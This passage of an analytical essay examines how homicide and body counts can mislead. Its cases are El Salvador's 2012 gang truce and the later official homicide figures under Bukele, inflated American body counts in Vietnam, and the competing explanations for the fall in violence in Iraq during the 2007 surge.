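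If the truce also reduced killings in the comparison group, the method understates the number of lives saved. That may be one reason why Jones and Lloyd estimate that the truce prevented only 1,130 homicides in its first 14 months. If homicides had continued at the earlier average of 354 a month, there would have been about 2,500 more than there were, more than twice that estimate.

The net figure of 569 is a small difference between two larger estimates. It would drop to zero if the true number of homicides prevented were a third higher, or the later increase a quarter smaller. A simple comparison with 354 homicides a month instead shows a net reduction of about 1,400 from March 2012 to December 2015, even though that period includes the record year. However, the 736 homicides in January 2016 alone offset over a quarter of that reduction. The claim that the truce led to more deaths than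 it prevented is therefore much less certain than the claim that it reduced killings while it lasted.

It is also hard to say how much of the later violence the truce caused. Jones and Lloyd suggest that the gangs killed people to push the government back into negotiations. In the final period, homicides rose more in municipalities where one gang dominated than in those where rivals competed, so feuds between gangs were probably not the main cause. El Salvador Now adds that gang representatives met officials of both main parties to seek further concessions.

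But the researchers could not tell which victims belonged to gangs, or how many the security forces had killed during their crackdown. Killings by police could also rise in places that one gang controls. InSight Crime's *El Salvador Is Most Violent Nation in Western Hemisphere* lists other causes of the surge, including gang splits, infighting and vigilantes.

### Fewer killings, but the same gangs

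The truce was tactical. The gangs killed fewer people but kept their members, territory and income, and their leaders found it easier to give orders. The speed of the fall in homicides was a warning that it could be reversed. A jobs programme or wave of arrests is unlikely to cut a country's homicides by 60% in two months, but an order from gang leaders can, and they can withdraw it just as quickly.

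The truce may also have taught the gangs that they could bargain with the government over the number of murders. Before March 2012, gang leaders could expect little from politicians in return for fewer killings. Afterwards they knew that a lower count could bring transfers to better prisons, and that a rising count might bring officials back to negotiate. The government had effectively made the homicide count a target, and the gangs controlled both the killings and some of the evidence. Later allegations of secret deals suggest that politicians had also learned they could bargain over the count.

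Observers could see in 2013 that the gangs had kept their power. Thale and colleagues noted in April that street-level drug dealing continued, that police were raiding suspected gang members less often in many neighbourhoods, and that some analysts thought the gangs were consolidating their territory. Official extortion figures had fallen by only about 10%. El Salvador Perspectives' *The new normal* (2013) reported that police figures for the first four months of 2013 showed no reduction in robberies, kidnappings or extortion. Gang members in more than 15 areas had agreed to hand over weapons, but their agreement is not evidence of how many guns they kept.

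Another apparent but weaker warning was that homicides rose in 30% of municipalities between the first and second seven months of the truce, according to an analysis by Juan Carlos Garzón in the Wilson Center's *Latin American Program in the News*. The national total hardly changed, from 1,253 to 1,221, and the average municipality had fewer than five homicides in each period. With numbers that small, chance alone would produce a rise in roughly a third of municipalities.

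A lasting improvement would have been more likely if gang membership, weapons stocks and extortion payments by shopkeepers and bus companies had fallen along with homicides.

### Truces in Los Angeles and Trinidad

In 1992 two groups of gangs in Los Angeles, the Crips and the Bloods, made a truce. The homicide rate fell by 35% in the first three months and then doubled over the next eight, according to studies that Katz and colleagues cite. If it doubled from the lower level, it ended up 30% above where it had started. Anyone evaluating the truce after three months would have called it a success. The city also had riots that year, so the months around the truce were not normal ones for comparison.

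In Trinidad and Tobago, the government asked a parish priest to mediate, and several gangs agreed to stop settling disputes by killing. According to Thale and colleagues' summary of a panel discussion, the American criminologist Edward Maguire said the leaders used the truce to strengthen their hold on their own gangs. Violence later rose above its earlier level. The agreement covered only parts of the country, and outsiders attacked some gang members who had joined it.

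Maguire thought both truces failed largely because the leaders could not control their members. Salvadoran gangs were better organised, which probably explains why their truce held longer. But that discipline makes the end of a truce more dangerous, because leaders who can stop killings across a country can also restart them.

### The case for a truce

Supporters of the truce can point out that the worst killing came after the government abandoned it. Jones and Lloyd accept that negotiations can reduce gang violence, and they attribute the later harm to unstable truces, especially those the government goes back on. Their result is therefore a better argument against making a deal and breaking it than against all deals. Whitfield's *Mediating criminal violence* calls the truce fragile and imperfectly managed, but also a considerable achievement.

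Even a temporary fall gives a government time to offer young people other ways to earn a living, which is hard to do while gangs are fighting. El Salvador made little use of this time. Only about 3% of public security spending went on prevention, according to a World Bank official cited by Thale and colleagues. In April 2013, over a year into the truce, the government announced a $1 million project for areas with gangs, or about $57 for each gang member on the streets, based on a police estimate of 17,600. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, says that the public had gradually come to accept the truce, but that the government delivered less support than it had promised.

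The government also never gave the truce a legal basis, which discouraged businesses and aid agencies from helping and left the mediators exposed. Prosecutors later charged Mijango several times over his role. Harper's (2019) reports that some Salvadorans believe he strengthened the gangs and tried to enrich himself, while others credit him with saving thousands of lives.

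## El Salvador's homicide figures since 2019

El Salvador recorded 82 homicides in 2025, down from 3,346 in 2018. President Nayib Bukele, who took office in June 2019, credits his security policies. The count had already halved between 2015 and 2018, as the killing that followed the gang truce subsided.

| | Homicides | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3,346 | 50.4 |
| 2019 | 2,398 | 35.8 |
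| 2020 | 1,341 | 21.2 |
| 2021 | 1,147 | 18.1 |
| 2022 | 495 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 154 | 2.4 |
| 2024 | 114 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 82 | 1.3 |

The totals come from Diario Co Latino's *Los 82 homicidios ocurridos en 2025 fueron resueltos*, except the one for 2019. That total, 2,398, is the sum of the monthly police figures in Galdamez's *El Salvador Homicide Rate in 2025* (2025), whereas the newspaper prints 2,308. Galdamez also gives the rates up to 2024.

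El Salvador had recorded 61 homicides in 2026 by 16 November, according to EFE's *El Salvador registra 61 homicidios en lo que va de 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Gobierno salvadoreño contabiliza 61 homicidios en 2026* (2026) reports that prosecutors had counted 49 by the end of August, compared with 54 in the same months of 2025. Chance could easily explain that difference, since the coin-toss test gives a p-value of about 0.7. The fall from 114 homicides in 2024 to 82 in 2025 has a p-value of about 0.03.

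Two thirds of the fall in homicides since 2018 had happened by the end of 2021. In March 2022 the government began imprisoning suspected gang members on a huge scale, so the falls before and after that month need separate explanations.

### The alleged pact, 2019 to March 2022

Monthly homicides fell from 326 in April 2019 to 130 in August, and averaged 112 from Bukele's first month in office to February 2022. The government credits its Territorial Control Plan, which began in June 2019 and combined police and army operations with intelligence work and action against extortion. American prosecutors allege that MS-13 had also agreed to commit fewer murders in public.

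The *Indictment* (2022) of 13 MS-13 leaders at the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York alleges that the gang's leaders met government representatives many times after the presidential election of February 2019, including inside two prisons. Officials often wore masks, and gang leaders who came from outside carried official cards identifying them as intelligence or police officers. The gang wanted money, control of territory, easier prison conditions, shorter sentences and protection from extradition to the United States. In exchange, it agreed to reduce the number of "public murders" and to support Bukele's party in the 2021 legislative elections. But its leaders allegedly went on authorising murders in which the killers hid the body.

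If that is true, fewer murders and fewer visible bodies both lowered the homicide count, and the count alone cannot show how much each contributed.

The US Treasury had already sanctioned two Salvadoran officials in December 2021 for organising such meetings. *El Salvador Government Protection of MS-13 from Extradition Emerges in DOJ Indictment* (Sanz and Martínez, 2023) reports that the indictment draws on testimony from a dozen former gang members and on videos, phone calls and messages. The Salvadoran government also freed one of the alleged negotiators, Élmer Canales Rivera, although he had decades left to serve and the United States had asked for his extradition.

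Prosecutors still have to prove these accusations in court, and they may lose witnesses. In 2025 the United States sent César López Larios, another MS-13 leader facing charges, back to El Salvador. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) describes this as an apparent effort to stop him and others from testifying about the negotiations.

The government rejects the allegation. The day after the indictment became public in February 2023, it announced that it was transferring gang prisoners to a new "mega-prison". Sanz and Martínez describe this as a show of strength meant to dismiss any claim that the government had negotiated. The two sanctioned officials had not commented publicly on the American allegations by March 2025, according to Galdamez.

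The monthly counts fit the idea that gang leaders could raise or lower the number of killings. Prosecutors say that MS-13 called a general permission to kill "opening the valves". Police counted 68 homicides in March 2020, 147 in April and 66 in May. The April jump was far too large to be chance and too brief to suggest a lasting change in policing, but a short feud between gangs could also have caused it.

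El Salvador had 87 murders from 25 to 27 March 2022, according to the Inter-American Dialogue's *El Salvador: Security and Democracy* (2025). The authorities blamed the gangs. Police counted 165 homicides in the whole of March, which leaves about 78 for the other 28 days, or 2.8 a day. That is almost the same rate as in January and February, and the rate during the three days was about ten times as high. Any arrangement with the gangs had broken down, and they could still kill on a large scale after nearly three years of lower counts.

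### Mass imprisonment since March 2022

On 27 March 2022 the Legislative Assembly approved a *state of exception*, an emergency regime that suspends constitutional rights. Amnesty International's *“Security” Without Rights* (2026) lists the suspended rights: freedom of association and assembly, the right of detainees to know the reason for their arrest and see a lawyer at once, the 72-hour limit on detention without seeing a judge, and the privacy of communications. Police and soldiers had arrested 90,844 people by the end of 2025. The prison population grew from 39,538 just before the emergency to an estimated 118,000, or 1.9% of the country's people.

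Homicides averaged 94 a month in the 14 months before March 2022, and 19 a month from April to December.

Unlike a truce, mass imprisonment reduces the gangs' ability to kill, because members in isolated cells cannot patrol a neighbourhood, collect extortion payments or carry out an order to kill. Recorded extortion fell by 57% between 2022 and 2023, but by only about 10% during the 2012 truce. The extortion figures also come from the authorities, but they suggest that gangs lost income they would have had little reason to give up under a truce. The low homicide count has also lasted more than four and a half years, compared with about 15 months for the truce.

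The drop in homicides during the first weeks of the crackdown is weaker evidence that the gangs had lost the capacity to kill. Homicides fell from 76 in February to 23 in April, when most of the arrests were still to come. Many members who were still free must have stopped killing, perhaps because they were afraid or in hiding. Bargaining may also have played some part, since the American prosecutors allege that one MS-13 leader took part in negotiations with the government until September 2022, six months into the crackdown.

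Arrest counts are a poor measure of how much capacity the gangs have lost. Human Rights Watch says many detainees have no apparent connection to gang violence, and that police arrested people because of tattoos, false reports or pressure to meet quotas. Bukele acknowledged in November 2024 that police had arrested innocent people, and said the authorities had released 8,000. By the end of 2025 the security forces had seized about 5,180 weapons, roughly one for every 18 arrests. Many of those arrested may never have had a gun, but gangs may also have hidden some of their weapons.

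MS-13's leaders ran the gang from prison for years using smuggled phones and written messages, so the effect of imprisoning them depends on keeping them isolated. A senior gang leader told Sanz and Martínez's newspaper, El Faro, that gangs had moved whole groups of members to Mexico and Guatemala. EFE's *El Salvador reduce en un 28 % los homicidios* notes that the assembly had extended the emergency 46 times by January 2026, although the government claimed to have broken up the gangs' operations. If the gangs recover after mass releases or the end of the emergency, the low counts will have depended on holding tens of thousands of people in prison.

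### What the official count leaves out

The government has narrowed the inclusion rule while the count was falling:

| Deaths left out | Since |
|---|---|
| Suspects killed in clashes with the security forces | 2019 |
| Bodies found in clandestine graves | 2019 |
| Violent deaths in prison | March 2022 |
| Suspected criminals killed by civilians | 2022 or earlier |

The first two dates come from El Salvador Info's *El Salvador to omit key data from official homicide tally*, and the third from El Salvador Now's *Discrepancy Persists in El Salvador’s Violent Death Toll Since 2022* (2025), a translation of a newspaper report. IRTF Cleveland, an American human rights group, described the exclusion of killings by civilians during the first year of the emergency, but it is unclear when the exclusion began. EFE says earlier governments counted deaths in clashes, skeletal remains and suspects killed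 by civilians. The official series therefore uses a broader count for 2018 than for later years.

El Salvador also departs from the Bogotá Protocol, the regional standard for counting homicides. Jeannette Aguilar, a security consultant, argues in El Salvador Now's *Lack of records for deaths caused by police and military questioned* (2025) that the United Nations crime classification requires countries to count killings by state agents, even those in self-defence.

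The homicide count has become much harder for outsiders to check. The forensic institute, whose separate count had matched that of the police during the truce, stopped publishing its reports in 2021, and the authorities have kept crime statistics sealed since 2022. El Salvador Now's *No official record of skeletal remains and graves since 2021* (2026) describes a reply to an information request in which prosecutors said they have no official reports on skeletal remains and clandestine graves found in the past five years. Police, prosecutors and the forensic institute now agree on a single annual total, so the public can no longer use the forensic figures to check those of the police.

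Official counts have differed. On social media, police reported 36 violent deaths from January to July 2025, while internal security cabinet reports listed 45. The annual total of 82 probably follows the higher series, because prosecutors had counted 54 homicides by the end of August.

The government also publicises days without homicides and claimed its thousandth on 30 August 2025. The number drops to 941 after removing days on which police killed alleged gang members in clashes, and to 914 after also using the forensic institute's reports. For 2026, Diario La Página's *El Salvador mantiene la tendencia de jornadas con cero homicidios durante 2026* (2026) gives 286 such days by 1 December, although its monthly figures add up to 284. The measure adds little to the annual count, because 82 homicides spread randomly over a year would leave about 290 days with none.

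Officials also say they solved all 82 homicides in 2025. That is easier to do if the count leaves out skeletons found in graves, because often neither the victim nor the killer has been identified.

### Could hidden deaths cancel the fall?

The official homicide count excludes some deaths, and adding plausible estimates of them raises the 2023 total considerably. El Salvador Info's *Central America Homicide Rate* adds 38 excluded deaths to the 154 official homicides, which raises the rate from 2.4 to 3.0 per 100,000 people. In *The Problem With El Salvador's Crime Numbers*, former US Army officer Jeremy Giles estimated a much higher total of 288, which would mean that the official count missed 47% of killings (Giles, 2024).

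For 2025 it is possible to make a deliberately high estimate from three groups of deaths:

- Human rights groups documented at least 470 deaths in custody from March 2022 to December 2025, or about 125 a year.
- Police and forensic staff found 17 bodies without a defined cause of death in April 2025, according to El Salvador Now's *April left 17 bodies in El Salvador without defined cause of death* (2025). The same number every month would be 204 a year.
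- In June, El Salvador Now's *Organizations report 38 violent deaths not officially registered in El Salvador* (2025) described another set of missing cases. If 38 went unregistered every three months, that would add 152 a year.

Counting all of these deaths as homicides gives about 560 for the year, although this would count some deaths more than once and include many prisoners who may have died of illness.

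| | Deaths | Per 100,000 people | Change in deaths since 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, official | 154 | 2.4 | −95% |
| 2023, with 38 excluded deaths | 192 | 3.0 | −94% |
| 2023, Giles's estimate | 288 | 4.5 | −91% |
| 2025, official | 82 | 1.3 | −98% |
| 2025, deliberately high estimate | about 560 | 8.9 | −83% |

If killings had not fallen since 2018, the 2025 count would have to be missing about 3,260 of them, or nine a day. That is 40 of every 41 killings, assuming police recorded every one in 2018. If they missed some that year, the number missing in 2025 would have to be even larger.

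Disappearances cast more doubt on the fall in homicides during the alleged pact than on the overall decline. Prosecutors' figures show that unexplained disappearances doubled from 595 in 2020 to 1,191 in 2021, according to IRTF Cleveland. This increase is consistent with the prosecutors' allegation that MS-13 hid bodies. If every missing person had been murdered, killings would have risen by 21% instead of falling by 14%. Even then, the 2021 total would be 2,338, which is 30% below the number of homicides recorded in 2018, and that number excludes disappearances.

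To cancel out the fall in homicides in 2025, there would have to be 2.7 times as many hidden murders as there were disappearances in 2021. Nobody can rule this out from disappearance figures alone, because the public data on missing people is incomplete. But so many deaths would be hard to hide, since thousands of families would be looking for relatives every year. Journalists and human rights groups have documented hundreds of uncounted deaths, although their work has become harder. At least 140 journalists and activists fled the country between May and September 2025, and the rights group Cristosal closed its offices there.

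In El Salvador Now's *The two faces of security* (2025), activists allege that prisons bury six to eight bodies a day in mass graves. That would mean 2,200 to 2,900 deaths a year, which would nearly cancel the fall in homicides and is around 20 times the number that rights groups have documented. Nobody has verified the allegation, and a claim of that size needs evidence such as burial records, satellite images or the names of the dead.

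Surveys support a real decline. The university polling institute IUDOP found that the number of crime victims rose until December 2022 and then fell sharply, reaching a record low in 2023 and 2024. In another IUDOP survey, two years into the emergency, 87% of respondents said they felt safer. These results do not come from police records, but some respondents may have been afraid to answer honestly. AmericasBarometer found that the share of Salvadorans who feared criticising the government rose from 70% in 2016 to 89% in 2023. This fear is more likely to distort opinions about the government than reports of a robbery.

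Migration data give little help in judging whether El Salvador has become safer. Fewer people might leave a country that had become much safer, but The Boston Globe's *El Salvador’s migration success story doesn’t add up* shows that Salvadoran migration to the United States changed in largely the same way as migration from Guatemala and Honduras. Jobs, American border policy and other influences common to the three countries could hide an effect of lower violence.

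Criminologist Carlos Carcach accepts that homicides have declined but raises a harder problem for the official figures. In El Salvador Now's *Criminologist challenges data on 1000 homicide free days* (2025), he notes that people used to attribute about half of homicides to gangs. Half of the 2018 total is about 1,670, so even removing every gang member should have left far more than 82 homicides.

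Undercounting may explain part of this gap. The gangs' share may also have been much higher than half, because by the security minister's account 97% of homicides used to go unsolved. The crackdown has also put about 3.3% of all men in prison, some of whom might otherwise have killed someone in a fight or at home. Given these explanations, the very large fall is probably real, but the official figure of 82 is probably too low.

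### Violence by the state

In January 2026 Bukele complained that critics look at "only a tiny slice of the data", as El Salvador in English's *President Bukele Says Selective Crime Data Oversimplifies El Salvador’s Security Transformation* (2026) reports. He pointed to decades of violence at the level of a war zone. According to Infobae's *El Salvador experimenta descenso sostenido en homicidios durante la última década* (2026), he also said that 90% of the homicides in 2025 came from domestic violence or drunken fights between friends, and that the government could not put a police officer in every home. The official breakdown roughly matches this, classing 74 of the 82 cases as social or family "intolerance" and eight as ordinary crime. But the count leaves out bodies in clandestine graves, where gang victims are most likely to be.

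The number of lives saved is the government's best argument. If homicides had stayed at the 2021 level, the country would have recorded about 3,400 from 2023 to 2025 instead of 350. The difference is several times the roughly 570 deaths in custody that EFE reported by November 2026. Voters appear to have found the results convincing, since they re-elected Bukele in 2024 with 83% of the vote.

Critics answer that the government has replaced some gang violence with violence by the state, which the homicide count excludes. In August 2022, sources in the forensic institute attributed 35 of 73 prison deaths under the emergency to violence and 22 to medical neglect, according to El Salvador Perspectives' *El Salvador's historically low homicide rate* (2022). Forensic experts who examined photographs from two later cases for Human Rights Watch (2024) found signs of trauma that may have contributed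 to the deaths. Some prisoners would die of illness in any system this large, so the total number of deaths does not show how many people guards or other prisoners killed. The authorities could reduce the uncertainty by publishing autopsies.

If the counts by rights groups and EFE are comparable, about 100 detainees died between December 2025 and November 2026, while the official homicide count for 2026 reached 61. If at least two thirds of the detainees' deaths were violent, killings in custody would have exceeded the entire official count.

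Deaths are also only part of the harm. Amnesty International documents torture and short-term enforced disappearances, in which officials refuse to acknowledge holding someone. It concludes that the abuses could amount to crimes against humanity. The Inter-American Dialogue notes that crimes against women have not fallen as much as homicide and extortion. Of Salvadorans surveyed by IUDOP in March 2024, 26% said they had experienced or witnessed mistreatment by the security forces during the emergency.

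## Body counts in Vietnam and the fall in violence in Iraq

Unlike El Salvador's government, which wanted a low count of deaths, American commanders in Vietnam wanted a high one, because they were counting enemy dead. From 1965, American combat troops fought alongside South Vietnam against communist guerrillas in the South, known as the Viet Cong, and North Vietnam's regular army.

### Why commanders counted the dead

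Armies usually judge their progress by the cities and territory they capture, but a guerrilla war offers few such gains. Washington also never let the army launch large ground invasions of North Vietnam or Laos, according to *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a history of the Vietnam War. Commanders therefore hoped to win by attrition. If the communists lost more fighters than they could replace, their forces would shrink until they gave up. The moment when losses overtook replacements was known as the *crossover point*.

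Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, encouraged the reliance on numbers. He had begun his career analysing statistics on air operations in the Second World War.

After a fight, soldiers counted the enemy bodies they could find, and their officers reported the number up the chain of command to the American headquarters in Saigon. For every 100 known dead, headquarters added 28 for fighters who would later die of their wounds or be permanently disabled. By 1967 it was adding 35, which raised estimated losses by about 5% for the same number of bodies.

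An officer who reported a low body count could be denied promotion. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces against Iraq in 1991, recalled superiors radioing him for a body count after a battle and telling him to make one up if he had none. Other officers included civilians caught in the crossfire in their counts. *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) recounts a conversation Kinnard overheard in Vietnam, in which a colonel told a general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied, "Well, brigade commanders aren't," implying that commanders were easy to replace.

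Short postings added to the pressure. Askonas (2017) notes in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* that officers usually held a field command for six or twelve months. Winning a village's support for the government took much longer, so the body count was the one result an officer could reliably change before his next appraisal.

### An unreliable number

In 1974 Kinnard, by then a political scientist, sent 60 questions to 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. About 111 of them, or 64%, replied. Of those, 61% said that body counts were "often inflated", Frank Jones reports in War Room, the Army War College's online journal. That means at least 39% of all the generals Kinnard asked held this view. According to his obituary, Kinnard later told The Washington Post that the 61% had called the counts "grossly exaggerated", but the survey answer was about how often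 officers inflated the counts, not by how much.

In the same survey, 55% called the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each death on their own side, a misleading guide to progress. Headquarters also counted the two sides' dead by different rules. It added an allowance for enemy fighters who died of their wounds, but until late 1967 its figures for South Vietnamese soldiers left out those who died after reaching medical care. Including them raised the 1966 count of South Vietnamese combat deaths by 26%, from 9,469 to 11,953.

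Captured weapons provide a rough check on the body count because their figures were much more reliable. In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. Some fighters may have carried off their comrades' rifles, and porters may have been unarmed, but a large number of civilians among the dead would also produce this gap.

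Yet the total body count for the whole war may not have been too high. *The War in Numbers* estimates that fewer than half of communist deaths happened where the other side could count the bodies. Artillery and bombs killed people in places that troops seldom inspected, communist units carried away their dead, and disease killed others. These uncounted deaths may have offset the invented ones. The United States claimed 851,000 communist soldiers killed from 1965 to 1972. Vietnam's government later reported 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing for the whole war, though both figures look like rough estimates.

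Askonas thinks the American total was wrong by no more than 15% to 20%. He argues that artillery and air strikes accounted for the largest share of the count and that the deaths they caused were assessed more carefully. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that troops seldom inspected the targets.

Even if the two errors cancelled out over eight years, they may not have done so in any one month or province. An officer who reported 250 imaginary deaths misled his superiors about his own district, even if units elsewhere had missed real ones. A rise in the monthly count could mean more killing, more made-up deaths or better access to the battlefield.

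### What a true number would have missed

An army that loses 100,000 soldiers in a year and adds 110,000 is growing, but even a perfect count of its dead would not show this. American commanders could not tell whether they had reached the crossover point without also knowing how many fighters the enemy had and how quickly it replaced them.

The estimates of enemy strength were worse than the body count. The figure for irregular fighters stayed at exactly 112,760 from May 1966 until October 1967. In the summer of 1967, analysts found evidence of a total well above 400,000, while the official figure given to the press was 297,000. The two top generals, William Westmoreland and Creighton Abrams, feared how the press would react to an increase and suggested leaving out the part-time militias.

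The total then fell from 295,840 in September to 235,852 in October. This 20% drop came from removing the militias and political workers from the count, while the estimates for guerrillas and support troops had risen. Anyone who compared the two totals without knowing this could have concluded that the enemy had lost about 60,000 people in a month.

On 31 January 1968, as the communists began the nationwide attacks called the Tet Offensive, headquarters listed 55,744 North Vietnamese soldiers in units in the South. By July it had revised the January figure to 93,501, so its original count had missed about two in five of them.

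The enemy could also control its losses by choosing when to fight, an ability that Askonas says American commanders badly underestimated. Viet Cong units that had suffered heavy losses could wait for the Americans to leave an area and then return. A falling body count could therefore mean that the guerrillas were beaten or that they were avoiding battle, and a rising one could mean that they had gone on the attack.

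The communists suffered very heavy casualties in the first half of 1968, but they still gained ground. American officials graded each hamlet by how firmly the government controlled it, and the share under reasonably secure control fell from 45% in January to 40% in May. The fighting also killed an average of 403 Americans a week for 21 weeks.

Those losses did later weaken the communist forces, and by early 1970 the share of hamlets rated reasonably secure had risen to 81%. But fewer than 4% were in the top category, and officers whose careers depended on these grades could influence them too. The gains slowed in 1970 and 1971 and reversed in 1972, and South Vietnam lost the war in 1975.

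### The case for counting

Askonas defends the body count on the grounds that a war without front lines needed some measure of progress. The Saigon headquarters collected more than 180 measures, and he says Westmoreland knew the limits of the body count. Much of the fighting was against large, organised units, whose losses were worth knowing. Askonas thinks the count would have stayed useful if headquarters could have collected it in secret. The problem, as Goodhart's law suggests, was that officers were judged by the number they reported.

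People outside the military command could also find bad news in the statistics. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau used the kind of figures McNamara trusted to argue that the war was going badly. He was furious and asked the Secretary of State to make sure it never happened again, but by December he was admitting that the bureau's conclusion was right.

Some commanders managed without the body count. General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, told HistoryNet that he did not know his division's count and "didn't care a hell of a lot". The military was justified in counting the dead because it needed information, but it did not have to promote officers for high counts.

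### The fall in violence in Iraq

In Iraq, American commanders wanted the count of deaths to fall, and it fell in 2007. The United States had invaded in 2003, and by 2006 its troops were fighting Sunni insurgents, including al-Qaida in Iraq, while Sunni and Shiite armed groups killed each other's civilians.

| | May 2007 | December 2007 | Monthly average, June 2008 – June 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
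| Civilian deaths | over 1,700 | about 500 | about 200 |
| US military deaths | 126 | 23 | under 11 |

*Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012) uses figures from the casualty-tracking website iCasualties, which show that civilian deaths in Iraq fell by about 70% in seven months and by nearly 90% in the longer run. Attacks and other uses of force recorded by the American-led coalition also began to decline in May 2007.

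Violence in Iraq did fall. The military cannot easily hide its own soldiers' deaths, which fell by 82% while the extra troops were still in the country. Iraq Body Count, a non-profit group that uses news reports and hospital and morgue records, also found a steep drop in civilian deaths. Its monthly figures are higher than those in the table, so the size of the fall depends on the source.

Surveys provide a check that does not depend on anyone recording deaths. *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq* (Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues, 2013) cites polls in which 61% of Iraqis said in August 2007 that security in the country had worsened over the previous six months. In March 2008, only 26% said so.

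There is much less agreement about the cause. Four changes happened close together:

- In January 2007 President George W. Bush announced the *surge*, about 30,000 extra troops under a new commander, General David Petraeus. He moved soldiers from large bases to small ones among the population, and told them to patrol on foot and protect civilians.
- In the *Anbar Awakening*, which began in late 2006, Sunni tribes and insurgents in the western province of Anbar turned against al-Qaida in Iraq. The movement spread, and by the end of 2007 about 100,000 "Sons of Iraq" were working with the Americans, who paid each fighter $300 a month.
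- In August 2007 the Shiite leader Muqtada al-Sadr declared a ceasefire for his militia, the Mahdi Army.
- Militias had driven many people, mostly Sunnis, out of mixed parts of Baghdad, so fewer possible victims lived within their reach.

### Did the surge need the Awakening?

Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro argue that the surge and the Awakening depended on each other. They used 193,264 coalition records of violent incidents from 2004 to 2008, and interviewed 70 coalition officers to find out when the Sons of Iraq started work in each of 38 areas. They then measured how fast violence was changing in the three months before and after that date.

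The trend was more sharply downward afterwards in 24 of the 38 areas (63%). The average decline went from 2.5 to 5.8 percentage points a month, with each month's incidents measured as a percentage of the area's worst month. Biddle and colleagues estimate that, at the slower rate, violence could have taken more than three years to fall to the level that Iraq reached within months.

The count of 24 areas is weak evidence by itself. If each area were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time. The size of the change is more persuasive. For every interval from one to twelve months, the decline nearly doubled or more than doubled.

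Earlier deals support the argument that the Awakening needed American protection. Sunni groups had tried to break with al-Qaida in Iraq four times between 2004 and early 2006. In the last attempt, al-Qaida killed almost half of the founding elders of the Anbar People's Council, and the group broke up within weeks. The Sons of Iraq faced similar attacks but had far more help from American troops.

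In a reply published alongside that of Hagan and colleagues, Lindsay and Long, who had both worked in Anbar, deny that extra troops were necessary. They say Anbar had calmed down before the surge, and that a single battalion of marines was enough to support one tribe's revolt in 2005. Biddle and colleagues answer that Anbar already had five times as many troops per person as Baghdad. They accept that their data can't separate the effect of more troops from that of new tactics, because Petraeus introduced both at about the same time.

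In *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, Minkov and Tikuisis conclude from the same kind of military records that violence had generally peaked before the surge. Where it had, the extra troops may have sped up the decline but cannot have started it.

Hagan and colleagues object that the study includes no areas where the Sons of Iraq never appeared. They also re-examined eight of the 24 supporting areas and found that violence was already falling before the Sons of Iraq arrived. If those eight don't count as support, only 42% of the areas fit the theory. Biddle and colleagues reply that their critics re-examined only areas that supported the theory, so the share that fit could only fall. But Biddle and colleagues did something similar when they offered special explanations, such as unusually high troop numbers, for 11 of the 14 areas that did not fit.

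The lack of a comparison group is the more serious weakness. By September 2007 the Sons of Iraq were operating in 25 of the 38 areas. Anything else that reduced violence across the country in the second half of that year would make their arrival look more effective than it was.

### The ceasefire

Hagan and colleagues think al-Sadr's ceasefire did more to reduce violence than the Sons of Iraq did. In Iraq Body Count's figures, deaths fell from 2,390 in August 2007, when he announced the ceasefire, to 1,287 in September.

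However, on 14 August four bombers had killed more than 500 people in Yazidi communities in Sinjar, where the Mahdi Army had no fighters. Leaving out this attack reduces the fall from 46% to about 31%. Using a different version of the data, Biddle and colleagues calculate that, without the attack, deaths fell by 591 from July to August and by 462 from August to September. So the decline was under way before the ceasefire and did not speed up after it. The polls can't settle the question either, because the Sons of Iraq were also expanding in the months between them.

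The ceasefire may have been partly a result of the other changes. Biddle and colleagues suggest that al-Sadr feared a battle with American troops who no longer had to fight most Sunni insurgents. His militia had also just clashed with a rival Shiite group in the city of Karbala, leaving 52 people dead, and Lindsay and Long point to that fighting instead. Neither side has al-Sadr's own account of his reasons.

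### When the targets have gone

Killings can also fall because fewer potential victims remain. Suppose 10,000 Sunnis live in a district where a militia kills 1% of them each month, or 100 people. If 9,000 flee and the militia keeps killing at the same rate, 10 people die each month. The count has dropped by 90%, but each person who stayed is in as much danger as before. The people who fled may be safer, but they have lost their homes, which a count of killings leaves out.

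In the formula for a recorded count, exposure has fallen but the hazard rate has not. To measure that rate, an analyst would need to know how many people still live within reach of the militia that wants to kill them. The population of the whole city would be the wrong denominator, because many residents now live beyond that reach.

Biddle and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this explains the fall in Iraq. Much of the violence in 2005 and 2006 was in Anbar, which was almost entirely Sunni and had no mixed neighbourhoods to separate. Attacks across the country began to decline three months before sectarian killings did. In Baghdad, once the Mahdi Army had emptied a mixed neighbourhood of Sunnis, it used it as a base to attack the next one. By mid-2007 it had taken perhaps half of a Sunni area in central Baghdad that had been home to over 1.5 million people, so it still had many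 possible targets.

The evidence on Baghdad comes entirely from interviews with coalition officers. Lindsay and Long doubt that these officers would have known about much of the sectarian killing, or that the military's records would have included it. Musings on Iraq's *Critique of “Testing The Surge,” Article Misses Major Factors That Reduced Violence* (2012) also disputes the description of Baghdad as a relentless battle for territory.

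Separation could also have reduced the violence even if some targets remained. Lindsay and Long suggest that it created boundaries that the Sons of Iraq could defend for the remaining Sunnis. In east Baghdad, American troops built concrete walls around one of the few surviving Sunni neighbourhoods. The expulsions also gave Sunnis a strong reason to seek American help. Biddle and colleagues partly agree, since they think losing ground to the Mahdi Army did at least as much as the surge to persuade Sunni insurgents to change sides. Small Wars Journal's *Why Did Violence Decline During the US “Surge” in Iraq?* lists the Shiite victory in the civil war as one of several joint causes.

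Simple exhaustion therefore doesn't explain the national fall well, but the expulsions probably contributed to it. If so, violence fell partly because the people committing these crimes had largely succeeded.

### After the Americans left

The explanations lead to different expectations about when the violence would return:

| Main cause of the fall | Violence should return if |
|---|---|
| Extra troops and new tactics | American forces leave before Iraqi forces can replace them |
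| Deals with Sunni fighters | Pay or protection stops |
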